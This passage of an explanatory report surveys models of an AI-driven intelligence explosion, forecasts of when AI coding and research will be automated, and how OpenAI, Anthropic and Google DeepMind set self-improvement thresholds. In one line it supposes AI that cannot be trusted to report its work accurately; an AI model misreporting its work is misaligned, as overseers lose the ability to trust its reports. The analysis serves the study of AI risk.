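Researchers estimate *r* from past growth in software efficiency and research effort. During a long period of steady progress, growth in research effort must have roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so *r* equals the number of times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort. For example, if efficiency rises eightfold (three doublings) while the research workforce grows fourfold (two doublings), *r* is 1.5.

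Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. For two of the three, the 90% interval reaches below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists two of these estimates alongside his own and others, including one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

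| Estimate | What it covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but not by much compared with the width of their ranges. They are also all probably too high, because AI companies were buying far more computing power throughout the period, and some software improvements work well only with a lot of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have been impossible with a fixed stock of chips, which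 is what the scenario assumes.

Other omissions push the estimates down. Most estimates count only improvements in pretraining and leave out post-training and better tools. The equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can match a great one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no such number exists, a smarter AI would contribute more to research than the equation implies.

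The remaining problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, so the result changes if the field is defined too narrowly or too broadly. Existing estimates for AI research mostly concern the compute needed to train a model, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, and a company with millions of automated researchers would be far outside that range. Given this uncertainty, past software progress is compatible with an explosion but doesn't by itself make one likely.

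### Whether more thought can replace more chips

The equation has no term for experiments, which need chips no matter how many researchers there are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds one by making research effort depend on both labour and experiment compute. Whether research keeps accelerating in this model depends on how well one can replace the other (the elasticity of substitution, σ or sigma).

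| Value of σ | What it means | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Better-chosen and better-designed experiments can largely make up for a shortage of chips | *r* above 1, as before |
| Exactly 1 | Extra labour always helps, but with less force | *r* above 1 ÷ (labour's weight in research) |
| Below 1 | Extra labour on the same chips runs into a ceiling | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

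In the middle case, labour's weight matters a great deal. If it is 0.55, Greenblatt's guess for staff, *r* would have to exceed about 1.8, and only the language model estimate is that high. Whitfill and Wu find the last requirement fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could also set off an explosion if ideas got easier to find.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If chips can easily stand in for people, companies should have shifted strongly towards chips. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they found a σ of 2.58. That is far above 1, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an explosion.

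Then they changed one assumption and got the opposite answer. Perhaps what researchers need is not chips as such but experiments nearly as large as the leading models, and those models have grown enormously. The second version of the model therefore counts how many such experiments a company can run:

experiments = research compute ÷ compute used to train the leading model.

By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to pay, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. In the theory, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

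More efficient algorithms don't help in the second version. Suppose a company's research chips can run three experiments the size of its best model. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train any model, the company can either repeat the old experiments with half the compute or train a model that is effectively twice as large. If it trains the larger model, its research chips can still run only three experiments of that size.

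The available data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at all four companies, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore assumes that the number of leading-size experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make its result badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of the company's research and development compute and final training runs took 10%.

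The second version, taken literally, is probably too pessimistic, since researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, so the first version is probably too optimistic. An AI with excellent research taste might get better at predicting which methods will still work in large models. In that case, the past behaviour of human staff would be a poor guide.

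### How long each round takes

The equation also assumes that a better idea instantly improves the researchers who are looking for the next one. In practice, progress comes in rounds, in which an AI designs an improvement, people or machines train or rebuild the system, and the improved system starts work only after that. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that it has received too little attention.

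He illustrates its importance with an old example by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. If the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into four years. This requires the time per doubling to shrink towards zero. If every doubling takes at least a day, or even a second, only finitely many fit into four years, so the total gain is finite, however large.

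Ord's result rules out reaching infinity, but growth could still be rapid enough to be overwhelming. Suppose each round adds the square of the current level to that level. Starting from 1, the next four rounds bring it to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, even though every round takes equally long.

A realistic minimum length for each improvement cycle still matters in practice. In the example with *r* at 1.39, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. A company that had to wait three months for each new model would need a 64-fold improvement per model to keep up that pace. Improving the tools around a finished model is much quicker, but Ord expects those gains to run out unless the underlying model also changes.

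He finds it quite plausible that an explosion would go through several stages. Growth would speed up as machines replaced people and the rounds got shorter. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a steady exponential at a much higher rate than today's. Eventually it would level off at a limit set by the hardware, the algorithms or the training data. That limit might be far above human ability or only somewhat above it.

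This also means that nobody could recognize an unlimited explosion from a few months of figures. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, the measure would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite, even though the early figures would make it look as if it were heading for infinity.

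### Tasks that resist automation

Everything so far assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli instead asks whether a loop can sustain itself while people still do a shrinking share of the work. He separates two kinds of progress that *A* combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done per chip on those tasks.

Neither kind of improvement is enough alone. If AI became more efficient only at the tasks it could already do, the tasks left to people would limit the pace of research, as in Amdahl's law. If AI learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company would have to spread the same chips over more of them. He therefore derives a separate condition for each kind of improvement, and both numbers have to exceed 1.

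For efficiency he gets 1.07, the value in the table above. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff at AI companies about 2.4-fold, so efficiency has doubled slightly more than once for each doubling of staff.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. He estimates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people did 40% of the work before a doubling, they would do 16% after it and 6.4% after the next. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to extra computing power. On these figures, the human share is shrinking about 3.45 times as fast as a self-sustaining loop requires.

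That margin may be less comfortable than it looks, because the method assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. The agents in the shadow evaluations managed all the engineering but failed because of poor judgment. If the research tasks that need good judgment are the last to be automated, the human share could stop shrinking while the time horizon keeps rising.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, and including them would lower the figure. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws.

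Advances outside software could also strengthen the loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that abundant AI could boost other technologies and the production of goods and services. According to Chan and colleagues, the same four economists show in a technical paper that automating both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks were hard to automate, as long as automation advanced fast enough. The paper doesn't establish which tasks those would be or how much they would slow progress.

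Building on that paper, Cunningham and colleagues work out a simplified case in which the strengths of the separate feedback loops add up, and the total must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. Suppose better software feeds back on itself with a strength of 0.6. That loop would fade on its own. If AI also earned money that paid for more chips and data, with a strength of 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and the two loops together would sustain themselves. But the second loop is slower because building chips takes time, so it could more easily produce an acceleration over years than over months.

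An acceleration might also be short or narrow. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses chips at 50% of their capacity. AI could double the software's efficiency, but no further gain would be possible. If AI sped up only improvements of this kind, progress would speed up briefly and then stall. AI could also become extremely good at optimizing algorithms, where it can test every change immediately, while improving much more slowly in fields such as biology, where results come from laboratories. Ord similarly points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but does not specify how intelligent that labour becomes.

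### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure the current loop. They trace an improvement once around it and multiply three numbers:

(software progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of AI capability) × (AI capability per unit of software progress).

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

The paper sets the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the compute for experiments. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Data on how this score rises with training compute give about 6.5 for the third number, so doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points.

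The second number then has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive. At that rate, 4.5 points would roughly double research productivity, just enough to achieve the next doubling of efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, about 0.59. A doubling of efficiency would therefore raise research productivity by only about half, and progress would slow without more people and chips. The loop would have to become about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

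The 9% is only as reliable as the companies' reports, which come largely from staff judging their own speed. The first number is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that the efficiency of AI software as a whole improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the first number would be 2.1, the required gain per point would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. With a lower estimate for pretraining, 2.5-fold a year, the required gain would rise to about 18%.

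Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster, the same software progress has taken more of it, and the first number is lower.

In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result fits Anthropic's judgment that AI was well short of doubling its pace, so it is reasonable evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining by mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence of how close the threshold is.

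The result of Tadepalli's simulation depends heavily on the same missing measurement, the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, partly because outsiders have had little reliable information since 2024 about how much compute the leading companies use to train their models.

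## When forecasters expect coding to be automated

The best-known forecasts of when AI will do all the coding come from the AI Futures Project, and they have moved by years in both directions since April 2025. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. By November, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, which by definition is also an automated coder, during 2027. A simpler model that Kwa built in February forecasts near-complete automation of AI research in 2032.

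### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its current model in December 2025. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The model projects how effective compute will grow as companies add chips and staff and as AI does more of the work.

The projection has three stages. First, AI takes over coding until it qualifies as an automated coder. Next, its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. This stage is shorter if AI starts with good taste, and longer if the company is short of chips for experiments. Finally, AI does all the research, and each improvement helps produce the next.

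In the last stage, faster coding adds less and less because there aren't enough chips to run the experiments. The most important factor is whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Lifland's middle estimates in December 2025 implied that it would not. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. But Lifland was very unsure of these estimates, and the doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations.

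Some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are guesses, so the forecasters run the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges they find plausible. To predict when the automated coder will arrive, they also have to estimate how much effective compute it would take. They have based this estimate on METR's time horizon, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

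The time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, was the basis of the simplest forecast behind AI 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in March 2025 could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. They assumed that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's middle estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland's was ten years. They counted 2,000 working hours in a year, so these come to 250 hours and 20,000 hours:

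250 ÷ 0.25 = 1,000, or 10 doublings, which take 45 months (3.7 years)

20,000 ÷ 0.25 = 80,000, or 16.3 doublings, which take 73 months (6.1 years).

Lifland's requirement was 80 times Jurkovic's, but the difference adds only 2.4 years. Whether the doublings get faster or slower matters more. Both forecasters gave roughly equal odds to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last and to all doublings taking the same time. They gave a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer than the last.

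| Length of each doubling | Time to reach 1.5 months of work | Time to reach 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| Always the same | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 10% longer than the last | 5.9 years | 14 years |

These times leave out the speedup from AI helping with research, which brought the published forecasts forward. They also leave out the extra months needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough.

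One reason to expect each doubling to take less time than the last is that, for people, a two-month project isn't much harder than a one-month one, whereas a two-day task can be a good deal harder than a one-day one. Another is that an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which doubling at a constant rate never reaches. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many fit into 45 months. The forecast then hardly depends on the time horizon required to automate coding, but it depends almost entirely on the assumed speedup, which nobody can yet check.

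The newer model still has this problem. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that assuming steady doublings instead of accelerating ones would delay his forecast date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. If he also used the shorter doubling time of recent models, about four months, the date became 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa warns that changing only the setting for accelerating doublings could move the AI Futures Model's date from 2028 to 2049.

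### Extrapolating coding uplift

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the update extrapolates uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds.

Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were that uplift stood at 2, that the part added by AI was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Then

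(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, or about 4.2 doublings

4.2 doublings × 5 months = 21 months,

which leads to about May 2028. On the way there, uplift would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. If engineers at the leading companies were still only about twice as fast in the middle of 2027, the forecast would clearly be running late.

The result is much less sensitive to the target than to the starting point and the doubling time:

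| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

An uplift of 32 is the full model's middle value for an automated coder. Kokotajlo used a lower number because AI might be able to do every coding task but do some less efficiently than people. The last two rows use the results of METR's second trial, which METR considers too low.

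The 3.5-month doubling time is based on two surveys of Anthropic's staff. The first gave a median uplift of 1.25, and the second, seven months later, gave a geometric mean of 4. Subtracting the baseline of 1 from each, these figures imply that AI's contribution rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower.

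The forecasters argue that exaggeration by staff wouldn't distort the doubling time much unless it had grown between the surveys. But the two surveys didn't cover comparable groups of people, which weakens this argument.

AI could also greatly speed up engineers without replacing them. By Amdahl's law, an AI that instantly did 95% of the coding would make coding 20 times faster, but the company would still depend on its engineers for the other 5%. A reader of the August forecast made a similar objection and asked for evidence that AI could work independently of human coders. The full model assumes that AI will become able to do the remaining tasks too. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so it reaches 100% at a finite level of ability.

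### Extrapolating revenue

The revenue method assumes customers pay more for more capable AI. The leading developer's yearly revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by 15 points a year in August 2026. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much the company would earn when it first had an automated coder. They expect revenue growth to slow, and their middle estimates for the current rate are between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

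If revenue grows sixfold a year, two people whose estimates of the required revenue differ by a factor of ten will differ by only 15 months on the date. But revenue also depends on how many chips a company uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on them. A company that kept its best coding AI for its own research might even earn less as it approached the milestone.

Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. Still, this is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same few people chose the inputs and all three methods extrapolate from the same period of rapid progress.

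### How the dates have moved

In a note added to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that when they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for general intelligence to arrive, but their median estimates were later. The estimates differ because general intelligence might arrive much later than expected but can't arrive much sooner. Lifland's median estimate for the superhuman coder was 2030, although his two models gave 2027 and 2028, because he added time for mistakes he hadn't found yet.

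In May 2025, after outside criticism, Lifland corrected the models to better account for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This and some smaller changes moved his time-horizon forecast from August 2027 to February 2029, and his more detailed forecast from December 2028 to March 2030.

He later found an error in how the code estimated how much AI speeds up research on the way to the milestone. In one example, AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once there is a superhuman coder. The forecasters wanted the part added by AI to grow by equal factors, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a speedup of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead applied equal factors to the whole speedup, which gave 3.06. Research therefore went much too fast in the middle of the simulation, and the superhuman coder arrived about nine months too early.

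The December 2025 model moved the superhuman coder even later, from January 2027 in the old time-horizon model to December 2031, using Lifland's middle estimates. Two of the five extra years came from a smaller boost from AI before the milestone, partly because of the corrected error. Slower growth of the time horizon, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for experiment compute added about a year each. Most of the revision came from better modelling, and little of it came from disappointing progress in AI.

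The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026. Both forecasters concluded from METR's larger set of tasks and the results of new models that the time horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he required from three years to one. The AI Futures Project reported that these changes made Kokotajlo's date more than a year earlier and Lifland's almost two years earlier.

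| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's middle estimate | Lifland's middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The August update changed the methods more than the dates. It also clarified whether the dates allow for deliberate slowdowns. The group's documents had implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be no slowdowns. Since August, all of the dates have been based on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or the companies themselves held AI back, the milestone could come years later without proving the forecast wrong.

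Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the August model's forecasts were overconfident. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for problems it leaves out, such as AI that is technically skilled but can't be trusted to report its work accurately.

The group also checks its forecasts by comparing the pace of real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to 75% in July. In the scenario, coding is automated about 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 1.75 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.3 years, putting it in mid-2027. At 60%, it would happen in early 2028.

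An average like this can hide a large error in one of its components. According to a discussion at Second Thoughts, AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted at that point, and benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. Revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction, according to a reply. The forecasters now think they overestimated how much AI was helping when the scenario began, and they say this explains part of the shortfall. Even so, the speedup of research matters most here, so the average deserves less weight than the uplift forecast.

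Some critics think such models aren't worth much. The blogger titotal, who wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, said most of its objections still applied after the May corrections and advised people to choose plans that would survive being badly wrong about AI. The forecasters answered in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that they had never asked for complete trust in the model, and that the alternative was to rely on intuition alone. The revisions support both sides, since writing the assumptions down let outsiders find errors, but some of those errors shifted the forecasts by a year or more.

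### The November 2026 revision

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would require Anthropic's staff to be nearly four times as productive, which is close to the most generous reading of the company's survey.

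In August, the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. The six authors now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They tried several ways of dating it:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
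- Extending the share of Anthropic's research done at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Keeping only the simulations in the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also have had a speedup of only 1.2 in May.

The February date is the least convincing. Nearly all the simulations failed to predict what METR reported, and the few that succeeded may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model failed but reached no firm conclusion. The other methods don't rely on those simulations, but they extend trends that are mostly less than two years old.

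METR's estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, most of the argument for such a large revision no longer holds.

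Other forecasters reacted less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi is mainly surprised that so many people were surprised, since the companies had been reporting rapid acceleration for months. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

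Naam thinks the forecasts start from the wrong data. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This is a serious objection to any forecast based on benchmark horizons. It is a weaker objection to a forecast based on how fast Anthropic's models are improving, although METR judged that speed largely from tests with well-specified tasks.

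### A simpler model with a later date

Kwa built his model to see whether rapid automation still follows from more cautious assumptions. It has eight adjustable inputs, whereas the AI Futures Model has 33. Software efficiency *S* grows according to

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β).

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so once AI can do 90% of all tasks, each remaining task has ten times as many people working on it. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find.

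The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute (*C* × *S*) increases. In the middle of Kwa's range, AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, a ratio of 0.6 automated tasks to each unautomated one. At 99%, the ratio is 99 to 1, which is 165 times as high. With the middle value for the curve's steepness, this requires

165^2.85 ≈ 2 million

times as much effective compute. Kwa has software improving fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. At that rate, a two-millionfold increase takes 5.7 years, which leads to the autumn of 2031. In the full simulation, automation speeds up software progress, but chips and staff grow more slowly after 2029. Its middle estimate is 2032.

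Most of the differences from the AI Futures Model make Kwa's date later. In his model, AI never quite automates everything, and its gains per doubling of effective compute don't accelerate. A surplus of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another, so Amdahl's law applies in full. The model also leaves out superhuman research taste. However, it assumes that extra chips stay useful even when labour is scarce, which makes the date earlier.

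The dates are also for different milestones. Kwa's 99% covers all of AI research, including the planning and decisions that an automated coder doesn't have to handle. An automated coder could therefore arrive in 2028 and 99% automation of research in 2032, if AI's research taste takes a few years longer to develop than its coding ability.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls its inputs educated guesses. He doubts that anyone could test it against past data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. One of the two biggest uncertainties is how to measure algorithmic progress, and the lack of that measurement is also the main influence on Tadepalli's results. But the general conclusion holds under fairly large changes to the inputs. The model puts 99% automation after 2036 only if Kwa assumes both that automation responds slowly to better AI and that ideas quickly get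 harder to find. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

### How long before general intelligence

The AI Futures Project expects general intelligence to arrive soon after coding is automated. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. In November 2026, he and his colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. If it did, general intelligence would arrive less than a year after AI research is automated.

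Greenblatt's dates were later, but the gap between the automated coder and general intelligence was similar. According to *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an online summary of his early 2026 post, his middle estimates were mid-2031 for the automated coder and mid-2032 for general intelligence by the same definition, though he also gave a 27% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027.

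Public forecasts of general intelligence rarely include a date for automated coding. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, two public prediction websites, that gave a 50% chance of general intelligence by 2030. Lifland didn't expect even an automated coder until 2032. The public forecasters may have been more optimistic about AI, or may have been predicting something easier than an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

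Wording matters at least as much in surveys of academics. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. An AI that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the wording of the questions.

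Some AI companies have given much earlier dates. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction precise enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true. Anthropic uses the term for AI with very broad intellectual ability, so its prediction requires much more than an automated coder, and by an earlier date than Kokotajlo's August estimates gave for automated coding alone.

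## How safety policies use the threshold

An AI company can prepare for automated AI research without knowing when it will arrive. It can decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous and which safeguards each would require, then test every new model for those abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published policies of this kind, with thresholds for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research.

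### What each company measures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and "AI self-improvement", meaning an AI's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the AI itself more capable. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. For self-improvement, a model reaches them as follows:

- **High:** The model's effect equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.
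- **Critical:** The model can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs is enough. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks), at a pace the company can sustain for several months.

Before April 2025, OpenAI included self-improvement in a broader category, Model Autonomy, which also covered an AI's ability to act for long periods without direction and to copy itself. OpenAI then gave self-improvement its own category because a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities would be hard to track and could do severe damage that is hard to predict.

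Anthropic and Google DeepMind set different thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one level for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, contrasts Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speedup with OpenAI's fivefold one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for AI that had substantially accelerated AI development, and another for AI that could replace any team of Google researchers working on AI at a similar cost.

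| Policy | Help for researchers | Faster progress | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A good engineer's help for every researcher (High) | Five times the 2024 pace for several months (Critical) | A superhuman research scientist (Critical) |
| Anthropic (2025) | – | Twice the earlier pace | All the work of an entry-level researcher |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | – | Substantially faster than in the past | All the work of any team improving AI |

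The amount AI helps researchers is the earliest warning, but to measure it a company has to guess how much its staff would have done without AI. The pace of progress is closer to what people fear about automated research, but a company can confirm a sustained acceleration only after some of it has happened. Full automation might come too late to serve as a warning because, as METR objected in its review of Anthropic's risk report, progress could speed up a great deal before then.

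### The distance between High and Critical

A model can reach High without replacing anyone, because it only has to be as useful as an additional engineer for each researcher. The company's human engineers may still do everything the AI finds difficult, whereas an automated coder has to do all the coding by itself, including the hardest tasks.

The formulas that Kwa and Greenblatt use give a rough estimate of how much High would speed up AI progress. Suppose a researcher spends half the working week coding, and the AI adds the output of a full-time engineer who codes equally fast. The researcher then has three times as much code (1.5 weeks' worth instead of 0.5), which makes them √3, or about 1.73, times as productive by Kwa's formula. Greenblatt's formula converts this to 1.35 times the research progress and about 1.2 times the overall progress. To reach Critical, a model must make progress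 five times as fast or qualify as a superhuman research scientist.

OpenAI's framework has no level in between, where the automated coder probably belongs. Whether an automated coder would also reach Critical depends on who is right about bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 5 for the stronger superhuman coder is close to OpenAI's figure, but their multiplier covers only software progress. If those who expect a smaller effect are right, a company could stop needing human coders and still be far below Critical.

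The High threshold has attracted less criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review of the 2025 version, judges it "not too high", because a model that falls short of it isn't frightening in this respect. But the obligations at High are light. For self-improvement, OpenAI requires only that its security controls meet a set standard. For cybersecurity, it also requires protection against misuse before release and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI says that by the time a model reaches High in self-improvement, the company should have made significant progress on the much larger investments in safety and security that Critical would require.

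### The rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below that level. Both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. Astra is the first model rated High for self-improvement that OpenAI has released to the public, which does not rule out earlier internal use of such a model.

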